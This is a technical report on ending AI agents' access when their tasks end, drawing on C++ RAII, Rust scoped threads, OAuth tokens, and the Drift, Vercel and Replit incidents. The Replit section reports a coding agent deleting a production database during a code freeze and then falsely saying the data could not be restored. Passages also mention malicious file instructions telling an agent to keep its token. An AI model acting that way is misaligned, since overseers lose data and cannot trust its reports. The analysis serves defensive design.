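# Resource acquisition is initialization (RAII) applied to AI agent permissions: does access that ends with the task reduce lingering privileges?

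## The RAII idiom and the access that agents leave behind

Resource acquisition is initialization (RAII) is a programming technique from C++ that ties a resource, such as an open file or a lock, to the lifetime of an object. Creating the object acquires the resource, and destroying the object releases it. This keeps programs from holding resources they no longer need when a programmer forgets the cleanup code or an error skips it.

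AI agents raise a similar problem with permissions. An agent is a language model that uses software tools to read files, run commands and call online services. Many of these actions require a credential, such as a password, key or token, that proves a right of access. People usually grant this access for a particular task, but it often keeps working after the task ends and becomes a lingering privilege. A thief who finds the credential can use it, and so can the agent on a later, unrelated task.

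The remedy RAII suggests is to end access automatically when the task that justified it ends. Researchers who study agents rarely use the term RAII. They write about leases, task-scoped or just-in-time access, "lingering authority", and zero standing privilege, a policy under which no permission stays active between uses.

### How the idiom works in C++

Bjarne Stroustrup, who designed C++, defined a resource in an article for InformIT as anything that a program acquires from somewhere and needs to give back. A lock is a simple example. Two parts of a program can garble a file if they write to it at the same time, so each part first takes a lock, which only one can hold at a time, and gives it back after writing. If one part never gives it back, the other waits forever.

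The first function below handles a lock named `door` by hand. The second uses a guard, an object whose destruction releases a resource.

```cpp
void without_guard() {
    door.lock();
    write_entry();              // an error here skips the unlock
    if (disk_full()) return;    // so does leaving early
    update_index();
    door.unlock();
}
void with_guard() {
    std::lock_guard<std::mutex> g(door);   // takes the lock
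    write_entry();
    if (disk_full()) return;
    update_index();
}                               // gives it back on every way out
```

The first function releases the lock only if the program reaches the last line. If `write_entry` fails, it throws an exception, which makes the program leave the function immediately to find error-handling code elsewhere. If the disk is full, the function returns early. In both cases, the lock remains held. A programmer can add an unlock line before each exit, but has to remember every exit, including any that a colleague adds later.

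The second function has no unlock line. Creating `g` runs code called the constructor, which takes the lock. The object exists until the end of its scope, which here is the closing brace, and then other code, the destructor, releases the lock. The compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, adds a call to the destructor at every exit from the scope, so the lock is released whether the function finishes, returns early or fails. Just Software Solutions suggested in 2015 that "Destruction Is Resource Release" would have been a better name, since the release is the important part.

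RAII's treatment of errors goes back to Koenig and Stroustrup's *Exception Handling for C++*, a paper from AT&T Bell Laboratories that followed their conference presentations of 1989 and 1990. When an exception passes up through a function, the program destroys that function's local objects, then those of the function that called it, and so on until it reaches code that handles the error. This process is called stack unwinding. In one implementation that Koenig and Stroustrup sketch, a counter records how many objects the function has created so far, and the program destroys only those, starting with the most recent. If an object needs two resources and the second is unavailable, the program uses the same record to give back the first. Koenig and Stroustrup call the technique "resource acquisition is initialization" and note that it can manage locks. Wikipedia's article *Resource acquisition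 is initialization* dates the technique's development to 1984–89 and credits Stroustrup with the name.

According to cppreference's *RAII*, a page in an online manual for C++ programmers, a destructor must release the resource and must never throw an exception. Koenig and Stroustrup had the program terminate if a destructor threw an exception that escaped during unwinding from an earlier exception, because they saw no general way to decide which of the two errors should count. The rule is easy to keep when releasing a lock inside one computer, which hardly ever fails, but harder when cancelling a permission at another company over a network, where failure is more likely.

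### How agents get access, and why they keep it

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug and gives it write access to the repository, the shared store of the project's code. The fix takes 20 minutes. During that time, the agent starts a second agent, called a sub-agent, to run the tests, and schedules a nightly check to see whether the bug has come back.

The write access in this example could take several forms. The crudest is an API key, a long string that a service issues and accepts from anyone who presents it. In its August 2026 post *Back to the Future*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns that such keys don't prove who is calling and typically give access to everything the service offers.

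Many services use OAuth instead, a standard that lets a program act on a user's account without the password. *OAuth 2.0* (Hardt, 2012) describes two kinds of token. The program sends an access token with each request, which grants specific permissions for a set time. When the access token expires, the program can send a refresh token to the server that issued it and get a new access token. The program's access can therefore last much longer than any single access token.

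The IETF, which publishes the OAuth standard, addressed this in its January 2025 security guidance. A refresh token represents all the access the user granted to the program, and a thief who can replay one can use it to get access tokens. The guidance recommends that refresh tokens expire after a period of disuse, but lets the server choose how long that period is. In the bug-fix example, this expiry would not help if the nightly check used the refresh token, because each use would count as activity.

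In OAuth, "scope" means what a permission allows and on which resources. Programmers use the word differently, so from here on this report will call OAuth's meaning "breadth" and use "scope" for the stretch of a program or of work whose end triggers release.

An agent that works in a company's cloud systems usually has a role, a named set of permissions that an administrator assigns. In guidance from July 2026, Microsoft describes how roles grow. A team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because that is quick and the job seems to involve only reading. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, which requires write access. Instead of redesigning the role, the team grants broader access than it intended and rarely revisits the decision.

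Some permissions involve no credential. The harness, the ordinary software that runs a model's tool calls and starts and stops its work, may store the user's consent, for instance to edit files in one folder without asking again. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) examines stored consent in long-lived agents. A user approves an action when it is harmless, circumstances change and make the same action risky, and the harness doesn't ask again because of the old approval.

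Much of this access outlasts its task because it is easiest to set up that way. Long-lived keys and tokens are often the fastest way to get a prototype working, as NIST observes, and people leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. Companies commonly deploy short-lived agents, but not all of them issue short-lived credentials. Removing access afterwards takes extra work, and skipping it causes no visible failure.

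Removing an old credential, on the other hand, can break something. According to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), teams leave leaked secrets in place because they fear that replacing them will take a running system down. The company retested a set of leaked secrets that it had confirmed as working in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and over 64% in January 2026. For secrets from 2025, the share was 77%. The data cover leaked secrets of every kind, not just those of agents, and GitGuardian has an interest in the problem because it sells tools for finding them. Still, if organisations are this slow to retire credentials that have leaked, they are probably no quicker with those that nobody has reported.

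A credential's exposure window is the time when it works but no current task needs it. If the bug fix ran on a key valid for 90 days, the agent would need the key for 20 of its 129,600 minutes, and the exposure window would be more than 99.9% of the key's life. A one-hour token would leave a 40-minute window, and access that ended with the fix would leave none.

RAII limits only how long the agent has access. If, during the 20 minutes, the agent makes a mistake or follows a malicious instruction hidden in a file, the damage depends on how broad its permission is.

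### From objects to permissions

The idiom carries over to permissions part by part:

| In C++ | For an agent's permission | In the bug fix |
|---|---|---|
| Resource | Access | Write access to the repository |
| Constructor | Grant | The harness obtains a token as the fix begins |
| Scope | Task | The 20 minutes of the fix |
| Destructor | Revocation, an explicit act that ends a grant before it would expire | The harness cancels the token when the fix is finished |

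*Lingering Authority* (2026), a paper by Santos-Grueiro on coding agents, traces this sequence through a small job. An agent has to add a timeout setting to two source files. At first it can reach only one of them, along with that file's tests. A request for some packaging notes fails because the task doesn't need them. When the agent needs the second file, the system grants a temporary handle to it, and the agent makes its edit. The system then revokes the grant, and a later attempt to use the same handle fails because the handle is stale. If the handle had remained available after that step ended, it would have been what the paper calls "lingering authority." The temporary access lasts for a single step of the task, which is a stricter limit than the 20 minutes in the table.

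A C++ scope ends at a brace that the programmer typed, but a task has no such marker. The developer may regard the bug fix as finished when the tests pass, when a colleague approves the change, or a week later when no complaints have come in. Nobody can fully settle the end point in advance, because an agent often discovers what it needs only after looking at intermediate results. Somebody has to pick an event that counts as the end, and a badly chosen one either cuts the agent off before it has finished or leaves it with access it no longer needs.

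An agent can lose its access without being deleted. Microsoft distinguishes an agent's identity from its entitlements. The identity is the account that appears in logs and has a named person responsible for it, while the entitlements are the roles, tokens and approvals the agent holds at a given moment. Microsoft says most real deployments keep the identity stable. The time limit should apply to the entitlements, so that an agent gains extra privileges for one workflow and returns to a minimal baseline when the workflow completes. Microsoft warns that temporary access with no expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice.

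In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) invited comments from industry in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper. Its questions include whether an agent's identity should be fixed or specific to one task, according to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. For agents that keep memories and work across many sessions, Microsoft's separation of lasting identity from temporary access seems more workable. The developer can look up everything the bug-fixing agent did in the past month under one name, even though it had write access for only 20 minutes of that time.

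Revocation also depends on what security engineers call complete mediation, which means that every use of a permission passes through a check that can refuse it. If a service checks an agent's permission only at the start of a session, cancelling the permission midway changes nothing. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) explains that complete mediation is hard to achieve with agents because one action can set off effects in several tools, other agents and outside services, and a check on the original call does not cover them all. Microsoft accordingly wants each downstream service to re-check roles and permissions on every call.

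As Hardt notes, a token can carry its own authorization details and a signature. A service can then verify the token without contacting the issuer, but if it relies on the signature alone, it will keep accepting a revoked token until the token expires.

### What the mapping takes for granted

When RAII is applied to permissions instead of locks, it still assumes that the release always runs, that nothing inside the scope is still running when it does, and that no copy of the resource exists elsewhere. Ordinary C++ code usually satisfies these assumptions, but the bug-fixing agent can violate all three.

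Even in C++, the release does not always run. Koenig and Stroustrup make exceptions for hardware failure and for programs that terminate abruptly, and a Rust program can keep running without a guard ever releasing what it holds. An agent's harness can crash in the twelfth minute of the fix, before it revokes the token. It can also send the revocation request and get no answer, leaving the developer unsure whether the token still works. For this reason, engineers often add a lease, a grant that expires at a set time unless someone renews it, so that access left behind by a failed release lasts hours rather than years.

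The assumption that all work has stopped may not hold for the sub-agent. Suppose the first agent reports that the bug is fixed while the sub-agent is still running tests. If both agents share one token, revoking it makes the tests fail halfway. If the sub-agent has its own token, it keeps working after the parent's access ends. C++ had a similar problem from the beginning. Koenig and Stroustrup concluded that unwinding has to stop where a program splits into concurrent processes, so automatic cleanup does not cross from one line of execution into another. Zhou and Zhang list delegated agents that continue after the parent has changed its plan among the field's basic challenges.

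Attenuation is part of the answer. It means that an agent can pass on a permission only with the same or narrower scope, and for the same or a shorter time. A sub-agent that runs tests, for example, probably needs only read permission. Some systems that Zhou and Zhang survey use cryptography to prevent an agent from passing on more than it received. This limits scope more easily than duration, because the sub-agent's permission must still end when the parent's does. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found that researchers had largely not addressed revocation cascades, in which ending one permission ends all those derived from it.

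Copies are the hardest of the three to rule out. C++ does not let a program copy a `lock_guard`, so each one has a single owner, but a token is text that can be copied. The agent may have written it to a log, and the sub-agent may have saved it in a configuration file. Revoking the token at the issuer disables every copy, provided that services check with the issuer, but does not necessarily affect what the token has already been used to create or authorize. According to *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026), a token may, before it is revoked, have created another token, authenticated a job that persists, or authorized an operation whose final step no longer checks the token. Results that an agent has cached also remain readable after it loses access to their source.

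The nightly check is such a job. If it received its own credential during the 20 minutes, it will run every night, whatever happens to the first token. The developer may want this, because a check that stops when the bug fix ends is useless. In that case the check is a second task and needs its own grant, probably read-only, with its own end date and a person responsible for it, none of which an automatic release at the end of the fix can provide.

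## Incidents: the Drift and Vercel breaches, and Replit's deleted database

Like the nightly check, many commercial AI products need access for as long as the customer leaves them switched on. One is Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites for sales enquiries. It connects to a company's Salesforce account, which holds records of customers, sales and support requests. Drift's owner, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens for these connections, and in August 2025 attackers used the tokens to copy data from Salesloft's customers.

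### How attackers took Drift's tokens

Salesloft hired Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm, to investigate the breach, and published its findings on Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*. According to those findings, the attackers had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, between March and June 2025. They downloaded code, added a guest user and searched for further secrets. They then entered Drift's systems at Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider, and took the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other software.

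*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the theft of Salesforce data from 8 August to at least 18 August. The attackers exported records in bulk and searched them for passwords, AWS keys and other credentials. On 9 August they also used tokens from a related product, Drift Email, to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active access and refresh token that Drift held for Salesforce.

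Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, while Salesforce referred to a "small number of customers." The larger figure covers organisations that the attackers could have reached or tried to reach, at least one of which lost nothing. Nearly 40 companies had publicly disclosed that they were affected by the time CyberScoop published *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks*.

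Neither Salesloft's notices nor the Google report gives the age of the tokens. Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, writes that many had been issued months before the attack, but cites no evidence. Kolhe leads AI agent products at Okta, which sells identity software. The customers' own reports are more useful, because some customers had stopped using Drift before the attack.

### Would access that ended with the task have protected Drift's customers?

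Zscaler, a security company, stopped using Drift in July 2025 for reasons unrelated to security, but its token still worked in August. Attackers used it to copy customers' names, email addresses, phone numbers and licence details, along with the text of some support cases. Zscaler's security chief, Sam Curry, told CyberScoop that the company had planned to retire the token at the end of August and had deliberately waited to make sure nothing was still using it. If the token had stopped working when Zscaler stopped using Drift, the attackers could not have used it to copy this data.

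SpyCloud, another security company and former Drift customer, cut off the token's access only after learning of the incident. GitGuardian found that teams leave leaked secrets in place because switching off a credential might break something, and Zscaler waited for a similar reason. Automatic release would have removed the delay, but Zscaler would then have needed to know beforehand what depended on the token.

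Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, was still using the chatbot on its website, and it reconstructed the attack from its logs (Cloudflare, 2025). The attackers first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August at 22:14 UTC. They spent the next few days counting records, studying how the support team worked and checking how many requests they could make. On 17 August they exported the text of the support cases in 3 minutes and 22 seconds, then deleted the job to hide the export. Salesloft revoked the tokens three days later.

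No task ended during those days, because visitors could use the chat at any time, so a rule that ended access with the integration would have changed nothing. To benefit, Cloudflare and Salesloft would have had to choose a smaller scope, such as a single visitor's conversation, and have Drift obtain a new token for each one. But some part of Drift's system must then be able to obtain the next token with no person present, and an attacker who controls that system can do the same. In OAuth, refresh tokens allow this, and The Hacker News reported that the attackers stole those too.

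If the attackers had instead held only a one-hour access token that they couldn't renew, it would have expired long before they finished with Cloudflare's data, which took them four and a half days. But the export itself took under four minutes, and attackers who knew about the deadline could have skipped most of the preparation. A short-lived token would have made this theft harder and might have protected customers attacked late in the campaign, but it's hard to claim more than that. Cloudflare now changes the secrets for its Salesforce integrations every week, which limits how long a stolen secret stays useful, provided the thief can no longer access the place where the vendor stores the new one.

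Okta was also still using Drift, and the attackers tried Okta's token too. According to Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025), the attempt failed because Okta had set Salesforce to accept connections only from approved internet addresses, a control that does not depend on the token's age. Okta also recommends Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which ties a token to a cryptographic key held by the program that requested it, so that a copy of the token alone is useless. Okta supports DPoP in its own products, so it has a commercial reason to recommend it.

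Either measure would probably have helped Cloudflare more than a shorter token life, since both work while the integration is running. The attackers connected from rented servers and through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. But they had been inside Drift's AWS systems, and an address check might have let them through if they had sent their requests from there. Setting up address restrictions is also slow manual work, as Okta's security chief, David Bradbury, told CyberScoop, and many companies don't do it.

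Ending access on time could have helped more with the credentials the attackers found in the stolen data. Cloudflare's support cases contained 104 Cloudflare API tokens, which customers had pasted in while asking for help. Cloudflare replaced all of them and saw no suspicious use. If a token created for a support request expired when the case closed, a thief who read old cases couldn't use it. A customer who pasted in the token that runs a live website would need a different remedy. On 9 August, the attackers tested a Cloudflare customer's token that they had obtained elsewhere, and got an error because it was invalid.

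The cleanup also depended on who could revoke each credential. Salesloft could cancel the OAuth connections centrally by changing the keys that identified Drift to other services. But some customers had connected Drift to other software with API keys, and Salesloft had to ask them to revoke each key themselves at the service that had issued it. An automatic release would have the same limit, because code that Salesloft runs when a customer leaves can't cancel a key that only the customer controls.

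Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* describes the same kind of theft happening again within months. From late October 2025, attackers stole and reused tokens that connected Gainsight, another business application, to its customers' Salesforce accounts.

### Vercel and the office assistant

Attackers reached Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other companies, through an AI product that an employee had signed up for. The start-up Context.ai had released the product, AI Office Suite, in June 2025. Its agents helped build presentations, documents and spreadsheets and could also act in a user's other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but its Google Workspace settings apparently permitted this.

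In March 2026, Context.ai found an intruder in its AWS systems. It stopped the intrusion, notified one customer it had identified as affected, and shut down those systems and the office suite. In April, after hearing from Vercel, it concluded that the intruder had probably also taken some users' OAuth tokens before the shutdown and had apparently used one to enter Vercel's Google Workspace.

According to Vercel (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Workspace account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and moved on to Vercel's internal systems. There the attacker read customers' environment variables, which are settings a program reads when it runs and often include keys and passwords. The attacker got variables that customers had not marked as "sensitive", a setting that stops anyone from reading them back.

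Published accounts disagree about when the attack began. The security company Trend Micro first put the start at around June 2024, which would mean that the attackers went unnoticed for almost two years. Its corrected analysis starts with a malware infection at Context.ai in about February 2026. Vercel's notice gives no date for the break-in. It shows only that Vercel made the incident public on 19 April 2026 and closed it on 16 October.

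The June 2024 date can't apply to the stolen token, however, because the office suite did not exist until a year later. Context.ai's dates mean the token was at most nine or ten months old when the intruder took it, and the later version of Trend Micro's timeline is consistent with those dates.

Vercel has not published the total number of affected customers. It first identified a "limited subset" and later a small number of additional accounts. It also warned that the compromise of Context.ai's app could affect hundreds of users at many organisations.

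The case for task-bound access is stronger here than at Cloudflare, because making a presentation is a task that ends. If the employee's grant had expired each time a document was finished, the intruder would have found a valid token only while an agent was working on one. The protection would have depended on how the employee used the suite, which Context.ai does not describe. Expiry would almost certainly have prevented the Vercel breach if the employee had tried the suite once and forgotten about it, but if the employee used it daily, an intruder who stayed in Context.ai's systems for a week could have waited for the next token.

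Context.ai had another chance to end the access when it closed the product in March. With no tasks left to run, the product no longer needed any of its grants. But shutting down the servers where tokens are stored does not cancel the tokens at Google, which would keep accepting a copy. Context.ai's statement describes closing its AWS environment and hosting but does not mention cancelling users' grants. Revoking every grant on the day of the shutdown would have kept the attacker out of Vercel's Workspace if the attacker had not already entered, but the public dates don't show whether the entry came before or after the shutdown.

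The breadth of the token's permissions mattered at least as much as how long it lasted. With "Allow All" permissions, one working token gave wide access to the employee's account. A token that only allowed the agent to edit a single presentation would have been far less useful to the attacker, even if it never expired.

Vercel warns customers that deleting a project, or even their whole account, does not make them safe, because the stolen keys may still open the databases and services they belong to. Customers have to replace the keys first. In C++ terms, deleting the project destroys a copy of the key without releasing the access it gives, because nobody has told the service that issued the key to stop accepting it.

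### Replit's deleted database

The Replit incident involved no stolen credentials. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, a company whose service lets people create software by describing it. He documented the project on X. More than a week in, Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change anything, but the agent deleted the application's production database, which held real records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be restored.

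The agent had write access because it was building the application and hadn't finished, so the exposure window was arguably zero. Ending access with the task would have left that access in place, as would a one-hour token that the harness renewed while the agent worked.

The Replit deletion looks different if the freeze counts as the end of a scope. Lemkin's instruction removed the agent's reason to have write access, but not its reason to read the code or answer questions about it. If Replit had tied write permission to a "changes allowed" period, that permission would have ended when the freeze began, and the database would have refused the deletion. Instead, the freeze existed only as text in a conversation, which the model could fail to follow. Lemkin complained at the time that Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze.

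Such a rule requires separate credentials for the agent and the finished application, because the application has to keep writing to its own database during a freeze or its users can't save anything. Revoking the agent's own access achieves little if the agent can read the application's password in a configuration file. Someone also has to declare the freeze. Lemkin did, but plenty of users would expect an agent not to touch live data and never announce anything.

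Replit responded mainly by narrowing what the agent could access. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company was introducing automatic separation between development and production databases, so that an agent could experiment on the development database without touching the production one. It was also working on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change code. For this accident, the separation seems a better fix than a rule triggered by the freeze, because such a rule would have blocked the deletion only once the freeze started, and the same command a day earlier would have destroyed the same records.

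### How common is access that never expires?

The security company BlueFlag, which sells software for controlling developers' access, measured tokens for code repositories in its report *The State of Developer Risk 2026*. According to Pogorelec (2026), 99% of the tokens had no expiry date, 84% allowed changes to code, and about 47% had gone unused for more than 90 days without anyone revoking them. The organisations BlueFlag measured are not a random sample of companies, and the tokens belong to all kinds of automated tools, not just AI agents.

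GitGuardian's retest supports BlueFlag's finding, since most of the leaked secrets it checked still worked years later. GitGuardian tested only leaked secrets, whereas BlueFlag counted tokens inside organisations whether or not they had leaked. Both companies sell products that address the problem they measured, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, but the 99% figure would have to be very wrong for the true share to be below half.

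Kolhe also reports that credentials stay active for an average of 47 days after anyone needs them, and that 51% of organisations have no formal process for revoking long-lived ones. Kolhe attributes the 47 days to OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, but describes no sample for either number. The delay is at least plausible, since Zscaler meant to keep its Drift token for one to two months after it stopped using the product.

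BlueFlag's numbers also allow a rough estimate of how many tokens a task-bound rule could remove. Since 99% of the tokens had no expiry date and 47% were idle, at least 46% were both. Most of those probably resemble Zscaler's token, and ending them would do little harm beyond breaking the occasional yearly job. The other half or so had been used within the previous 90 days or were too new to tell. Some of these serve short jobs with a clear end, while others, like Cloudflare's chatbot connection, serve continuous work.

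Coding assistants usually work under a developer's identity and inherit that person's permissions. Pogorelec reports that 68% of the developer and service accounts that agents used had administrator permissions. When an assistant shares a developer's account, the harness has no separate grant to revoke at the end of a job, and cancelling the account's access would also lock out the developer. For access to end with the task, the organisation would first have to give the assistant its own credential.

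## Rust's scoped threads: when the automatic release never runs

Once a coding assistant has its own credential, software has to cancel it when the job ends. RAII leaves this to a guard object and assumes that the guard's destructor always runs. In 2015, the developers of Rust, a programming language that uses RAII, found that ordinary code could lose a guard without running its destructor. They withdrew scoped threads, which depended on such a guard, shortly before releasing version 1.0.

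### How scoped threads worked

Rust's designers wanted to rule out memory errors, such as a program using memory it has already freed. The compiler rejects code that might do this, unless the programmer marks it `unsafe` and takes responsibility for it. All other code counts as safe.

Threads make this harder. A thread is a line of execution that runs alongside others in the same program and shares their memory. If a function starts a thread that uses one of the function's local variables, the function may return first, and the variable disappears while the thread is still using it.

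`thread::scoped` was supposed to solve this. It started a child thread and gave the caller a guard, `JoinGuard`. As long as the guard existed, the compiler stopped the parent from touching or freeing the data that the child was using. At the end of the scope, the guard's destructor made the parent wait for the child to finish before using the data again. Rust's *Struct std::thread::JoinGuard*, a documentation page from early 2015, labels the guard stable and describes the wait as necessary for memory safety.

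### How ordinary code could lose the guard

A compiler developer with the username arielb1 reported that a program could lose the guard through a reference cycle. Rust's `Rc` pointer type lets several parts of a program share a value. It counts the pointers to the value and runs the value's destructor when the count reaches zero. If the value contains an `Rc` pointer to itself, that pointer keeps the count above zero, so the destructor never runs.

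`Rc` normally gives read-only access, so a program couldn't close such a loop with `Rc` alone. But another standard type, `RefCell`, lets a program change a value after sharing it. Beingessner (2015), in *Pre-Pooping Your Pants With Rust*, combined the two in a few lines of safe code that take any object and lose it without running its destructor. The sketch below calls that function `leak`:

```rust
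let mut count = Box::new(0);
{
    let guard = thread::scoped(|| *count += 1);  // the child changes count
    leak(guard);               // the destructor will never run
}                              // so the parent doesn't wait here
drop(count);                   // frees memory the child may be using
```

The child thread starts adding one to `count`. `leak` then puts the guard in a cycle that nothing else points to. By the closing brace, the compiler treats the guard as gone and lets the parent use `count` again, although the parent hasn't waited for the child to finish. The last line frees the memory, but the child may still write to it. Whether anything visibly goes wrong depends on which thread is faster, so a test could easily miss the bug.

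Few programmers would write this on purpose. But Rust's guarantee covers all safe code, including code that somebody wrote by mistake.

### Why Rust did not guarantee destructors

Many Rust programmers, including Beingessner, who worked on Rust's standard collections, had assumed that safe code could not discard an object without running its destructor. They reasonably inferred this because `mem::forget`, a function that does so, was marked `unsafe`.

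The Rust developers considered making the assumption true. They would have had to fix known bugs in which an error inside one destructor stopped others from running, prevent harmful `Rc` cycles, and search the standard library for other leaks, some of which they expected to miss. Arielb1 suggested labeling types that are safe to leak and allowing only those in `Rc`. But the label would have spread into a lot of code unrelated to threads.

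Version 1.0 was three weeks away when Beingessner wrote, and the developers chose the least disruptive option. They stopped marking `mem::forget` as `unsafe` and said the standard library would always try to run destructors but would not guarantee it. Any type that needed its destructor to run for memory safety was now considered faulty, so they had to remove `thread::scoped`. Rust programmers still call the episode the "leakpocalypse", according to without.boats' *The Scoped Task trilemma*.

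Other guards needed only a small change. Rust's `drain` removes items from the middle of an array one at a time, and its destructor closes the gap afterwards. If the destructor never ran, the array would still list items whose memory the program had freed. Beingessner's fix first shortens the array's recorded length to exclude those items, and the destructor later restores the correct length. If the destructor never runs, the program loses some data but never exposes freed memory. In a master's thesis later that year, *You Can't Spell Trust Without Rust*, Beingessner explains that scoped threads had no such fix because the guard could not invalidate all the data that the child thread was borrowing.

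### The repair

The replacement is called `thread::scope`, without the final "d". Instead of returning a guard, it takes the code that needs the threads and runs that code itself:

```rust
thread::scope(|s| {
    s.spawn(|| *count += 1);
});                            // continues only when the child is done
```

The function passes in an object, here `s`, that the code uses to start its threads. The Rust source code shows that the function counts the threads still running and returns only when the count is zero. If the code inside fails partway, the function catches the error, waits for the threads, and then passes the error on.

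The caller still gets a handle for each thread, but memory safety no longer depends on what the caller does with it. If the caller drops the handle, the function still waits for the thread. If the caller leaks it, the count never returns to zero and the function waits forever. That hang is a bug, but the child thread can't write to freed memory.

Beingessner explains that the caller never owns the guards and so can't lose them. Crossbeam, a third-party library, already offered this design in 2015. The Rust team added the design to the standard library in version 1.63, in August 2022.

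### Structured concurrency

`thread::scope` follows a rule called structured concurrency, which requires work started inside a scope to finish before the scope ends. The blog post *Structured concurrency & Go* credits the term to Martin Sústrik, the creator of the messaging library ZeroMQ. Nathaniel J. Smith argued for the rule at greater length in *Notes on structured concurrency* (2018), an essay about Trio, his Python library for running tasks concurrently.

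Most languages let a function start a background task and return immediately. Smith points out that the caller then can't tell whether the function's work has finished without reading its code and the code of everything it calls. Automatic cleanup stops working too. Suppose a program opens a file for the length of a block, and something in the block starts a background task that reads the file. When the block ends, the program closes the file while the task is still reading it, and the task crashes. In the bug-fix example, the sub-agent has the same problem if the harness revokes the shared token while tests are still running.

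In Trio, a task can start other tasks only in a "nursery", a block that doesn't end until every task inside it has finished. If one task fails, Trio cancels the rest and waits for them to clean up before passing on the error. A task can outlive the function that started it only if the function's caller passes in an open nursery, which still waits for the task to finish. A developer could likewise start the nightly check in a longer scope with its own grant.

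According to Smith, programmers get the full benefit only if they give up the older ways of starting background work. It is hard to hold an agent to that if it can run shell commands, because it can start a background process or schedule a job, and a harness that tracks only the sub-agents it launched will wait for neither. Even when the harness tracks the work, cancelling a task in an agent framework doesn't always stop everything the task started.

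### Exits that skip destructors

Rust still can't guarantee that destructors run. A project goal for 2026–2027, *Immobile types and guaranteed destructors*, includes exploring types that a program cannot forget. Their main use would be scoped tasks in asynchronous code, where a function can pause while it waits for something. `thread::scope` is safe partly because it blocks its caller until the threads finish. But the caller of an asynchronous function can leave it paused forever, so the code that waits for the child tasks may never run. A harness that saves an agent's session to disk has a similar weakness. If the revocation step comes at the end of the session and nobody resumes the session, the token stays live.

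No language rule can guarantee that cleanup runs every time a program ends. The Rust documentation for `mem::forget` cites `process::exit`, which ends a program without running destructors. An abort, an immediate stop that programs use when they can't safely continue, also skips them. The operating system can kill a process, for instance when memory runs out, and a power failure stops the whole machine. Cleanup steps on the machines that build and test software can fail for the same reasons.

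Beingessner accepts that such exits will happen, because for most resources they do little harm. Either the resource no longer matters once the program has ended, or the operating system reclaims it. An abort is harmless even with scoped threads, because it ends the child threads at the same time as it releases the memory they were using.

An agent's token stays valid when the harness stops. The operating system can't reclaim it after a power failure, because the record that makes it valid is on the issuer's servers. A sub-agent on another machine can keep using the token.

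### Who should release an agent's access

Suppose the developer gives the bug-fixing agent a tool for revoking its own token and tells it to use the tool when it finishes. The agent could still fail to release the token, just as the Rust program that held a `JoinGuard` could fail to trigger its release. It may run out of time before the last step, or wrongly conclude that it still has work to do. A file could also contain a malicious instruction to keep the token. Rust's compiler can at least reject some faulty programs before they run, but nothing comparable checks what an agent will do. Replit's agent, which deleted a database during a code freeze, had also received the freeze only as an instruction.

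The harness should therefore treat the agent as `thread::scope` treats the code it runs. The harness should obtain the token, start the agent, wait for the agent and its sub-agents to stop, and then revoke the token whether the work succeeded or failed. If the harness adds the token to each of the agent's requests, the agent never sees the token and can't copy it into a log or pass it to a sub-agent. The agent can still misuse the access while the task is running.

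However, copying Rust's repair exactly would create a new problem. `thread::scope` can safely wait forever because it only has to keep data from disappearing too early. Permissions are dangerous when they end too late, and a harness that waits indefinitely for a stuck sub-agent keeps the token live the whole time. The harness therefore needs a deadline, after which it revokes the token even if some work is unfinished. The sub-agent's tests may then fail halfway, but that is usually less harmful than leaving the token live.

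If the harness crashes before it revokes anything, a lease that the issuing service enforces still ends the access. This resembles Beingessner's fix for `drain`, which makes the array safe at the start in case the destructor never runs. With a one-hour lease, a crash twelve minutes into the bug fix leaves the token live for at most another 48 minutes, unless something renews it.

A backstop of this kind matters more for credentials than for memory, because a leaked credential can cause harm far beyond the program that leaked it. When a Rust program leaks an ordinary object, it wastes some memory until it exits. Even the flaw in `thread::scoped` could directly corrupt only the program's own memory, and a restart would clear that corruption. A leaked token works from any computer that can reach the service, unless the service restricts where or how it can be used. Restarting a customer's machine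 would not have stopped the attackers who stole Drift's tokens, because they used them from rented servers.

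## GitHub Actions: a token that ends with the job

GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs on code stored at GitHub, already gives each job its own credential, the `GITHUB_TOKEN`, which expires when the job finishes. Developers use GitHub Actions to test and publish software, and they can also run coding agents in it. A file called a workflow lists the jobs and the events that start them, such as a new bug report or a set time each night. Each job runs on a machine called a runner, usually a temporary one that GitHub provides.

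### How the job token works

GitHub creates the token just before the job begins, so nobody has to store it beforehand. The token works only on the repository that contains the workflow, and the workflow's author can list what it may do there, job by job. In the bug-fix example, one job could run the tests and another could push the finished fix. This sketch omits the steps of each job:

```yaml
jobs:
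  run-tests:
    permissions:
      contents: read          # may read the code
  push-fix:
    permissions:
      contents: write         # may change the code
      pull-requests: write    # may propose the change for review
```

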